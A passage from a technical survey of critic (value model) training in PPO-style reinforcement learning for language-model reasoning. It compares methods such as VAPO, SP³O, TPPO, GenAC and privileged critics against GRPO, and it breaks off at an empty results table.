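Li and colleagues found a different fault, which they call value flattening, in critics trained with $\lambda = 1$, where the reward doesn't fade. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems, stopped 64 of the policy's responses at 19 points each, and had the policy generate 128 to 256 continuations from each point, enough to estimate most values to within about 0.04. The estimated values often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

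The critic was not simply failing to learn. As training went on, it became better at telling successful responses from unsuccessful ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. Li and colleagues connect this to the critic's loss. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, and $\bar{v}$ the average prediction over the response. Each error then has two parts:

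$$v_t - R = (\bar{v} - R) + (v_t - \bar{v})$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the tokens gives a cross term, $2(\bar{v} - R)$ times the average of $v_t - \bar{v}$. That average is zero by definition, so

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

The first term is the error in the mean, and the second penalises variation within the response. In the worked example, the correct values before the four steps are 0.60, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.10, and the outcome is 0. These values give a loss of 0.316 + 0.077 = 0.393. A critic that predicted the mean, 0.56, at every step would have a lower loss, 0.316, even though it would not detect the sign error.

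This decomposition is exact, but it does not prove that critics must become flat, because the correct values still have the lowest average loss over unlimited solutions. However, each single solution trains the critic to make its predictions within that solution more alike, and the critic can learn the drop at the sign error only from differences between solutions. The penalty is therefore most likely to matter when the training data contains too few similar solutions to show those differences.

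Li and colleagues identify the similarity of neighbouring states as a second cause of the flattening. Successive states differ by one token, so the critic represents them almost identically and they produce nearly the same update. Thousands of such updates per response push neighbouring predictions towards each other. Training the critic at only a few widely spaced tokens reduced the flattening. This supports the explanation but doesn't separate the two causes, since the change weakens both.

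To see whether the problem is specific to language, Li and colleagues also tested a critic on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent tries to cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The agent's moves are partly random. Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. When they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate, so flattening can occur without text. But a larger grid also has more squares to learn under the same settings, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the loss and how much from too little training.

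The damage depends on $\lambda$. If predictions are completely flat within a response and $\lambda = 1$, every token receives the same credit, $R - \bar{v}$. PPO then behaves much like GRPO, but it also has to train a critic. With flat predictions and $\lambda = 0$, only the last token would receive any credit.

### Predicting the wrong direction

The size of a change in value matters less than its direction, because a critic that gets the direction wrong reverses the relative credit of neighbouring tokens. At $\lambda = 1$, the difference between their advantages is exactly the predicted change:

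$$\hat{A}_t - \hat{A}_{t+1} = V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

Wang and colleagues, who developed TPPO, measured how often a PPO critic correctly predicts whether the value rises or falls between points in a response. At five stages of training, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote eight responses to each of 64 training problems. They estimated the value at nine points in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length, using 128 continuations per point, and compared the change between neighbouring points with the change the critic predicted. The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time. When a response falsely claimed that "The only solution is x=0", the estimated value fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

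Some of the measured changes are too small to trust. At the first stage, a third of the intervals showed no change, and only 40% showed one larger than its standard error. This noise would pull even a good critic's score towards 50%. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, removing the least reliable cases barely helped: a standard critic scored 50.5% on all non-zero changes and 51.2% on those larger than their standard error. Because the policy was fixed in this test, a changing policy can't be the only reason the critic scores poorly.

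The measurement is coarse because a tenth of a long response can contain many steps. A critic could value some steps within an interval correctly and still get the overall change wrong. But if it can't identify whether a whole tenth of a response helped or hurt, it is unlikely to assign credit reliably to single steps.

PPO still improved the policy a great deal. In the same study, it raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 23.1% to 37.5%, close to the 38.5% reached with GRPO. This was possible because these runs used $\lambda = 1$. By the baseline proof, the outcome therefore still provided the correct average direction, and the critic could help by predicting which problems and responses were likely to succeed.

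### Does a larger critic help?

Shan and colleagues found that larger value models had about the same average error as smaller ones. They fixed the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its outcomes. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training for each size, and trained ten models per size with different random seeds. They tested the models on 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 problems, using reference values estimated from 16 continuations of each partial solution. At every size, the error varied sharply with the seed.

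In a related test on the same kind of problem, a standard critic had a mean squared error of 0.067, or a typical error of about 0.26 in the predicted chance of success. Noise in the 16 continuations can account for at most 0.016 of the 0.067. The critic also compared alternatives poorly, picking the better of two possible continuations of a partial solution 60% of the time and the best of eight 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 12.5%.

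Shan and colleagues use complexity theory to explain the lack of improvement. A standard critic reads the text and outputs a number in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work showed that Transformers, the networks behind these models, can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰ in one such pass, if their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages. The class P contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, including problems that seem to need many calculations done one after another.

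In earlier work, Guhao Feng and Han Zhong constructed decision problems in which computing the best achievable value is as hard as any problem in P. A single-pass critic of fixed depth is confined to TC⁰, however large it is. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most researchers believe, such a critic cannot compute those values for inputs of every length. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this restriction, so Shan and colleagues propose a critic that reasons before it predicts.

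The argument shows that some value functions are hard, but not that those in mathematical reasoning are. The constructed problems use the value of the best possible policy, whereas PPO's critic predicts how one particular policy will do. The result also concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, while PPO needs only useful approximations on responses of limited length. A deeper network might provide these even if no network of fixed depth could solve the general problem. Shan and colleagues acknowledge a gap between theory and practice, since their argument assumes the critic's reasoning can grow with the problem, while a real critic's reasoning has a fixed limit.

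The experiment also does not isolate limited expressiveness as the cause. All the critics learned from solutions labelled only with their outcomes, so small and large critics could also have had similar errors because they had too little information about individual steps. The differences between seeds fit the complexity argument poorly. Critics of the same size have the same theoretical limits, so if some seeds end with much lower errors than others, the rest must have fallen short of what the network could represent, which suggests a problem in training.

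## Can value models be made more accurate?

Since 2025, researchers have reduced critics' errors by changing how critics train, how they compute their predictions and what information they receive. The policies trained with these critics usually improve too, by one to ten percentage points over PPO with a more ordinary critic. But the policies have not improved most where the critics did, so better step values may not be the main reason for the policies' gains.

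### Pretraining and a longer lambda

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds on VC-PPO, which trains the critic before the policy and gives each network its own $\lambda$. VAPO makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on response length and adds four changes that do not concern the critic. The table shows how Qwen2.5-32B scored on the AIME 2024 competition when one change was removed at a time.

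| Version | AIME 2024 (% correct) |
|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper limit on clipping | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra training on its own correct solutions | 54 |
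| VAPO without 16 responses per question | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Three runs of the full VAPO method all peaked at 60% to 61%. DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and equal weight for every token, had reached 50% with the same base model. VAPO still scored 54% without its extra training on correct solutions, which DAPO does not include.

Yue and colleagues say the fall to 33% happened because the outcome reward faded before it reached early tokens. This implies that the critic's targets in that run used a $\lambda$ below 1. The result is better evidence than the VC-PPO experiments that a fading reward harms the critic.

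For a response of $H$ tokens, VAPO sets the policy's $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(0.05H)$. At 10,000 tokens that is 0.998, so the weight on later changes in value halves about every 350 tokens, compared with every 14 at the usual 0.95. The outcome's weight at the first token is still about $e^{-20}$, effectively zero. Credit for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions, which may be why pretraining the critic matters so much here.

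Later experiments favour giving the outcome more weight. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the model learned the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. With $\lambda = 1$, it avoided the fall but learned more slowly. The best compromise gave the outcome a weight of about 8% at the first token. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) found that $\lambda = 0.999888$, which gives the outcome a weight of 40% at the start of an 8,192-token response, produced clearly better policies than $\lambda = 1$.

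VAPO's advantage did not carry over when Wang and colleagues, who developed TPPO, reran it on smaller models. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 32.0% with VAPO and 34.6% with PPO, while Qwen3-8B-Base scored 37.6% with VAPO and 37.5% with PPO. One likely reason is that the PPO baselines differ. The original baseline used $\lambda = 0.95$, so VAPO relied less on nearby predictions than the baseline did, whereas the rerun's baseline used $\lambda = 1$, so VAPO relied more on the critic. Wang and colleagues also do not mention pretraining the critic for the rerun, the change that mattered most in the original experiments.

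### Training the critic at fewer positions

Li and colleagues, who diagnosed value flattening, changed only where the critic's loss applies. Their method, SP³O, trains the critic at the tokens 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, and at 95% as well if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. If $\mathcal{I}$ is this set of positions, the loss for one response is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

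The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's update stays the same.

To test whether this reduces flattening, Li and colleagues measured how far each prediction lies above or below the response's average and compared that with Monte Carlo estimates. The mean squared error was 36% lower than PPO's 30% of the way through the response, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. The critic trained only at these positions, so predictions between them may have improved less.

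SP³O raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests to 45.6%, compared with 37.6% for PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. Its lead was much smaller with Qwen3-8B-Base, which averaged 50.5% with SP³O, 48.5% with PPO and 47.9% with GRPO. On six tests of general reasoning, SP³O beat PPO by 7.3 points with the smaller model and 2.0 with the larger.

Using fewer positions is not enough to produce the gain. Three, four or eight positions gave higher training rewards than 16 or 64, which gave rewards close to those of ordinary PPO. But when Li and colleagues chose three positions at random, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6%, slightly below PPO. They infer that the positions must be well separated. A simpler explanation is that, if each token is equally likely to be chosen, the loss at random positions has the same average as the loss over the whole response, so the critic trains towards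 the same objective with more noise. Fixed positions change the objective, because no loss applies to the tokens between them.

The extra position at 95% also reduced repetitive responses. Removing it raised their share from 1.1% to 18.3% and lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 44.1%. Some of SP³O's success therefore depends on preventing faulty endings.

### Adding up changes in log-odds

TPPO's critic predicts how much each token changes the value and adds up the changes, whereas a standard critic predicts the value at each token separately. The calculation uses Bayes' rule and requires the reward to be either 1 or 0.

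Let $V$ be the chance of success before the policy writes token $a$. Let $p_1$ be the probability of writing $a$ in the continuations that will succeed, and $p_0$ its probability in those that will fail. The chance of writing $a$ and succeeding is $Vp_1$, and the chance of writing $a$ and failing is $(1-V)p_0$. The chance of success after $a$ is therefore

$$V' = \frac{V p_1}{V p_1 + (1-V)p_0}$$

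Dividing $V'$ by $1 - V'$ gives the new odds of success, which are the old odds multiplied by $p_1/p_0$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{V'}{1-V'} = \log\frac{V}{1-V} + \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The same rule applies to a whole step. In the worked example, the sign error lowered the value from 0.75 to 0.10. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 continuations from just before that step. On average, 750 succeed and 250 fail. If the sign error appears in 15 of the successes and 135 of the failures, then $p_1 = 0.02$ and $p_0 = 0.54$. Of the 150 continuations with the error, 15 succeed, so the value after the error is 0.10. In log-odds, the value starts at $\log 3 = 1.10$, changes by $\log(0.02/0.54) = -3.30$, and ends at −2.20.

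Wang and colleagues build this addition into the critic. The network outputs a number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, and the predicted value is

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. The critic trains on the same outcomes as before, but with cross-entropy instead of squared error. For a response with $T$ positions, the gradient for one output is

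$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_\phi(s_i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat{V}(s_t) - R\big)$$

Each output therefore learns from the errors at its own position and all later ones. After a mistake, a standard critic has to predict a low value at every later token, while TPPO's critic can lower its total once and keep it low. However, the learned outputs need not equal the true values of $\log(p_1/p_0)$. A standard critic could represent the same predictions, so any benefit must come from how the network learns.

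The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests after training with eight responses per question. SPPO predicts a single probability of success for each question and uses it as the baseline for every token.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
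| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

TPPO outscored PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points. With one response per question, it led PPO by 7.5 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and by 10.1 points on Qwen3-4B, which had already been through further training. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it scored 19.9%, above PPO's 16.3% but only slightly above GRPO's 19.0%.

TPPO also beat PPO by an average of 7.0 points on five programming tests with Qwen3.5-9B. The largest gap was on LiveCodeBench, where TPPO scored 73.1% and PPO scored 57.6%. The model had scored 61.9% before training with either method, so 4.3 points of that 15.5-point gap are there because PPO lowered the model's score.

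### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan and colleagues argued that a critic needs to reason in text because it can compute only a limited amount in a single pass through a network. Their method, generative actor-critic (GenAC), divides each solution into segments of about 120 tokens. After each segment, a second language model reads the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. Dividing the score by ten gives the predicted value. The second model's prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average success rate.

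The critic first learns to imitate analyses written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning while the policy stays fixed, with a reward of $1 - (R - \hat{v})^2$ for a prediction $\hat{v}$. This reward is highest on average when the prediction equals the policy's true chance of success. Finally, the critic and the policy train together.

The next table gives the mean squared error of predictions about Qwen3-8B-Base, with and without the description of the policy in the prompt.

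| Critic | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with no training on the policy's results | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The untrained Qwen model did worse than a critic that always predicts 0.5, which would have an error of at most 0.25. GPT-5 did much better, but its error was almost twice the 0.067 of a standard critic trained on the policy's outcomes. Training on those outcomes mattered more than imitating GPT-5. When Shan and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the final error was 0.056, only slightly above the 0.051 they got with it.

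The reasoning critic also had lower errors than standard critics at every model size. Its error fell as the model grew and varied less between random seeds. Its error was 20% lower than the standard critic's on the training distribution, and the gap widened on unfamiliar material, to 52% on AIME 2024 and 49% on science questions. It was also better at choosing the best continuation, picking correctly 71.1% of the time from two options, against 60.4% for the standard critic, and 33.2% of the time from eight, against 20.4%.

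The policy gained much less. GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO. The VC-PPO figure is the lowest of three runs, which averaged 50.9% and reached 51.2% at best. Shan and colleagues ran GenAC only once. Nearly all of GenAC's lead over the VC-PPO mean comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 questions, and it was slightly behind on three of the other four tests. They estimate that each GenAC iteration takes about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration.

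### Giving the critic the answer

A critic runs only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic a reference solution, or other responses to the same question with their rewards, and call it a privileged value function.

Extra information $z$ adds no bias at $\lambda = 1$ if, given the text so far, it is independent of the token the policy writes next. The average contribution of the baseline $b$ then splits into two factors:

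$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = 0$$

The second factor is zero for the same reason as in the ordinary baseline proof. A reference solution meets the condition because it exists before the policy generates anything, and other responses meet it because they are sampled independently. The response's own later text and outcome don't meet it. A critic given the outcome could predict it exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. When $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in a privileged critic bias the update just as errors in an ordinary critic do.

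Giving the critic a reference answer makes the value of a partial solution easier to estimate. It doesn't change the true value, because the policy still has to finish without the answer. In one experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues, the policy fills in a Sudoku puzzle one cell at a time. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether the cells filled so far are right, while a critic with the completed grid can check them against it.

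With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the privileged critic produced better policies than an ordinary critic in all four experiments. It also beat a group-average baseline in all three experiments that had one. The gain was largest on Sudoku and smallest on a mixture of short reasoning tasks with eight responses per question. The privileged critic's advantage in explained variance, the share of variation in rewards that a critic's predictions account for, was also largest on Sudoku and smallest on the mixture. Four experiments are too few to establish a general relationship, but they suggest that a more accurate critic can lead to a better policy.

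Qi and colleagues got more mixed results. When they gave the critic reference answers on a dataset of about 40,000 mathematics problems, the policy learned faster and scored higher on AIME 2025. On the set of 1,460 problems, the answers also sped up learning, but accuracy on AIME began to fall sooner, a sign of overfitting. In a third experiment, a language model graded open-ended responses against written criteria. Giving the critic those criteria raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

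Explained variance can be misleading. In another run, Qi and colleagues trained the critic on targets with $\lambda = 0.99$, which partly consist of the critic's own earlier predictions. Explained variance rose almost to 1 because the critic had become good at predicting its own outputs, but the policy's training remained unstable.

When no reference answer is available, a developer can limit the harm from a poor critic by mixing its predictions with a group average. Venkatraman and colleagues' version, TETHER, uses the baseline

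$$(1-\rho)\,\bar{R}_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $\bar{R}_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the question. Training starts with $\rho = 0$, and each batch updates $\rho$ towards the mixture that best predicted its rewards, for use in the next batch. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks in a second set of experiments. On Sudoku it still did worse than the group average alone, although $\rho$ rose higher there than on any other task. The critic had evidently become useful by the end, so Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that its errors early in training had held the policy back.

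### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in the policy

TPPO's results are hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues trained three critics with the policy fixed, then checked how often each correctly predicted whether the value would rise or fall over the next tenth of a response.

| Critic | All non-zero changes (% correct) | Changes larger than their standard error (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5 | 51.2 |
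| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7 | 51.1 |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7 | 53.9 |

TPPO's critic is only two to three points better than the standard ones and not far above guessing, yet the policy trained with it scored 8.4 points higher. When the policy and critic trained together, the gap in directional accuracy reached 6.8 points by the last stage, mainly because PPO's critic had become worse. TPPO's critic was still right only about 53% of the time.

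The direction of change may be the wrong thing to measure. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic supplies only a baseline, so the level of each prediction matters. Suppose the true value falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while the critic's prediction rises from 0.11 to 0.12. The direction is wrong, but both predictions are good baselines. On responses to AIME problems, TPPO's predictions were closer to Monte Carlo estimates than PPO's at every position measured.

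TPPO's gain must come from how its values change during a response, or from some other effect on training, rather than from a better estimate of each question's difficulty. SPPO and GRPO both use a baseline for the whole question, and both scored about the same as PPO.

Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO improved the sign accuracy of the advantages by 15 to 20 points over the last four stages, but this does not necessarily mean that credit assignment became much better. At $\lambda = 1$, any critic with predictions between 0 and 1 gives positive advantages throughout a correct solution and negative ones throughout a wrong one. The sign can then differ from the Monte Carlo reference only where all 128 continuations had the same outcome as the original response, because the reference advantage there is exactly zero. Almost any critic gives a nonzero advantage at those points, which counts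 as a mismatch.

PPO's policy seems to have produced more of these points. At the last stage, the estimated value changed in 48.6% of the intervals in PPO's responses and 67.6% of those in TPPO's. This difference of 19.0 percentage points is close to the 19.4-point gain in sign accuracy, and the two figures are within two percentage points of each other at all five stages. Most of the reported gain therefore probably comes from differences between the two sets of responses rather than a better critic.

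The critic's outputs also suggest that its prediction drifts slowly over a response instead of changing sharply at decisive steps. Before a response began, the critic gave nearly every question the same chance of success, about 49%. During the response, the average change per token was −0.0005 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If each token lowered the log-odds by 0.002, the predicted chance of success would take more than 1,500 tokens to fall from 75% to 10%. Sharp changes would be possible only if a few tokens had far larger effects than this spread suggests. Slow drift could still give better baselines late in a response, and would explain why the critic predicts local changes so poorly.

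Steadier training is another possible cause. TPPO's policy updates were smaller than PPO's, and its responses stayed varied for longer. Li and colleagues also found smaller and less variable updates with SP³O. But these observations come from successful runs and don't show whether steadiness caused the success.

Qi and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed one part of training at a time. With a standard critic and $\lambda = 0.99$, some predictions fell outside the range from 0 to 1 and training was unstable. Forcing predictions into that range made training stable. Training can also become steadier without changing the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO collapsed on the same problems until they replaced its limit on probability ratios with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability.

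TPPO's critic keeps its predictions between 0 and 1, but this accounts for only part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues gave a standard critic the same range and cross-entropy loss, the policy improved on PPO but did not match TPPO. They conclude that most of the gain comes from summing the changes. But when they kept the summing and went back to squared error, accuracy fell early and ended well below the other versions, so summing helps only with a suitable loss. This is probably because squared error barely corrects a confident mistake. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds contains the factor $\hat{V}(1-\hat{V})$, which approaches zero as the prediction approaches 0 or 1.

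Some evidence suggests that TPPO gives better relative credit to different parts of a response. This should matter most when $\lambda$ is low, because credit then depends directly on changes in predicted value. TPPO kept its lead over PPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and at $\lambda = 0$, where Wang and colleagues assigned credit by segment. However, although GenAC's critic improved much more at ranking alternatives, its policy gained only about one point.

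The strength of the baseline may explain some of that contrast. Three of the papers trained Qwen3-8B-Base and have six mathematics tests in common. The averages below come from their published scores, and those for Shan and colleagues' two baselines are means of three runs.

| Experiments | GRPO | PPO baseline | PPO with the new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (TPPO) | 43.4 | 41.9 | 50.1 |
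| Shan and colleagues (GenAC) | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.9 |
| Li and colleagues (SP³O) | 52.1 | 52.7 | 54.4 |

The PPO baseline in the SP³O experiments scored higher than the final policies from TPPO and GenAC. Training data and test conditions differ, so this doesn't show that ordinary PPO is better. But the gap between the weakest and strongest PPO baselines is nearly 11 points, larger than any gain from a new critic in the table, and the largest gain occurred where the baseline was weakest. GRPO, which has no critic, also scored poorly in the TPPO experiments, so a bad critic can't fully explain PPO's low score there. TPPO may be correcting a problem that better data or settings would also reduce, and only a comparison on the same training data would show how much of its lead remains.

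## When do value models and online training repay their cost?

A critic takes computing power that a developer could use to sample more responses. Online training spends most of its time generating new text, which offline training avoids by reusing old text. The published evidence favours a critic when each update uses few responses, particularly if they are long. Fresh responses also help, but a developer can get most of the benefit by replacing stored responses from time to time.

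### Why developers dropped critics

DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with GRPO to save the compute a critic needs, and much of the open-source community adopted GRPO after seeing how well the model reasoned. Wei and colleagues compare PPO with GRPO in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* and list the usual reasons for choosing GRPO: it needs less memory, is simpler to implement and doesn't depend on unreliable value estimates. The last reason was persuasive in early 2025, when PPO with its usual settings could still collapse on long reasoning.

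DeepSeek-AI also described two failed attempts to judge partial solutions. The first used process reward models. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling did not scale. The policy could also learn to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model took more resources. DeepSeek-AI concluded that such models can help to rank finished answers or guide a search, but were not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

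The second attempt was Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value model. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, so DeepSeek-AI limited how far each node could branch, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on the value model, which was hard to train.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an analysis of how research ideas develop, points out that DeepSeek-AI dates both failures only to the project's early stages. The failures are a reason to doubt that DVO's tree search would work at that scale, but they provide little evidence about PPO's critic, which learns from final outcomes and needs neither step labels nor a search.

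### A critic or a larger batch?

Wei and colleagues carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size (the number of responses used for each policy update) and used the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO so that only the advantages differed. In the mathematics runs, Qwen2.5-3B trained on 10,000 problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, Qwen3.5-4B learned to complete tasks by typing commands, over up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

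PPO used one response per question, and GRPO used up to 16. Wei and colleagues trained PPO's critic in advance and gave it information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution. They also varied $\lambda$, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic's later predictions. The table labels each version of PPO by the weight of the outcome at the first token of a long response, so a lower weight means more reliance on the critic. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests or two terminal tests.

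| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, weight 0.005% | PPO, weight 14% | PPO, weight 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
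| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points with four responses per update, by 1.9 with 16 and by only 0.8 with 256. Few developers would use batches as small as four or 16. On terminal tasks, PPO led by 2.9 to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses. These results matter more in practice because two recent critic-based methods used those batch sizes. With the largest batches, GRPO tied with the versions of PPO that gave the outcome more weight and, in mathematics, beat the version that relied most on the critic.

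The critic could also save computation. In the terminal tasks, PPO scored 33.8% with 128 responses per update and an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO scored 32.9% with 512 responses and 342 GPU-hours. The 91 hours exclude the critic's initial training, which took about 50 hours and served all the terminal runs. With that training included, a single PPO run would take about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 responses per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

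The fourfold saving may be too high, because every terminal run made 200 policy updates whatever the batch size. GRPO's 512-response run therefore trained on four times as many attempts as PPO's 128-response run. GRPO might have reached the same score with fewer attempts by making more updates with small batches, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

Whether GRPO is more efficient at large budgets also depends on which runs and tests are compared. PPO with 512 responses scored 38.8% on the two public terminal tests, almost the same as GRPO with 2,048, and used a quarter as many attempts. But on 500 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, that PPO run solved 62.3% and the GRPO run 70.8%, so the larger batch improved the model in a way that the public tests did not measure. Each terminal result comes from a single training run, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

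### Why the critic's lead fades

Wei and colleagues attribute the pattern to how accurately each method estimates the direction in which to change the policy. The ideal direction raises the average reward fastest, and each batch gives a noisy estimate of it. They focus on direction because common optimisers largely ignore the size of the estimate.

Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average estimate and the ideal direction, so that $c = 1$ means the method is right on average. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

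$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term $\nu/B$, but it cannot raise the result above $c$.

If GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, its $c$ is exactly 1, because subtracting the average reward of a group of $G$ responses multiplies the average estimate by $1 - 1/G$ without changing its direction. PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 has a lower $c$, because errors in the critic's predictions bias the update, but its $\nu$ can also be lower.

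Suppose that PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 16 responses, the expected cosines are 0.30 for PPO and 0.20 for GRPO. With 1,024 responses, they are 0.76 and 0.85. The two methods are equal when

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1 + 100/B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 400/B}}$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $B$ gives about 433 responses.

If PPO does not bootstrap at all, its $c$ is also 1. A useful critic then only reduces noise, so GRPO catches up to PPO as batches grow but never beats it. The ties in the table fit this prediction, since they involve the versions of PPO that bootstrap least.

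Wei and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. They estimated the ideal direction almost exactly from about two million attempts. The formula's typical error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's critic usually reduced noise. PPO's $c$ was below GRPO's in every comparison after the early updates, and its noise was lower in 66 of 90.

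The same account explains why a critic helps more on longer tasks. An update without a critic multiplies one final reward by the sum of the contributions from all $H$ actions. These contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Wei and colleagues prove that the variance of the update grows at most in proportion to $H$. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 with five actions per attempt to 4,032 with 200. A noisier estimator needs a larger batch to get equally close to the ideal direction.

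No one has yet confirmed this explanation for language models. GRPO did need larger batches to catch up in the terminal tasks than in mathematics, but those experiments also differed in the model, the kind of reward and the information given to the critic. Wei and colleagues used one starting model for each kind of task and did not vary the size of the critic. They also held the policy fixed when measuring, while in real training the two methods soon produce different policies.

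Two further results suggest that the critic's benefit does not come mainly from precise credit for steps. In the control tasks, PPO scored almost the same whether it used the critic only as a baseline ($\lambda = 1$) or also bootstrapped lightly from it. In mathematics, hiding the reference solution from the critic reduced the share of reward variation it explained at the last token from 0.97 to 0.53, but changed the policy's average test score by no more than 0.3 points. The critics with and without the solution were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, so the solution mostly improved later predictions, which seems to have made little difference to the policy.

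### Training on one response per question

GRPO has to finish several responses to the same question before it can compare them. When their lengths vary greatly, the short responses sit unused until the longest is finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by using a critic and one response per question. Its method, SAO, trains on each response as it arrives, while the policy continues to generate others.

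The experiment trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems using Python. SAO and GRPO both used 128 responses per update, and GRPO divided them among 16 questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over repeated attempts at each one. Each of the last three rows shows SAO with one part changed.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
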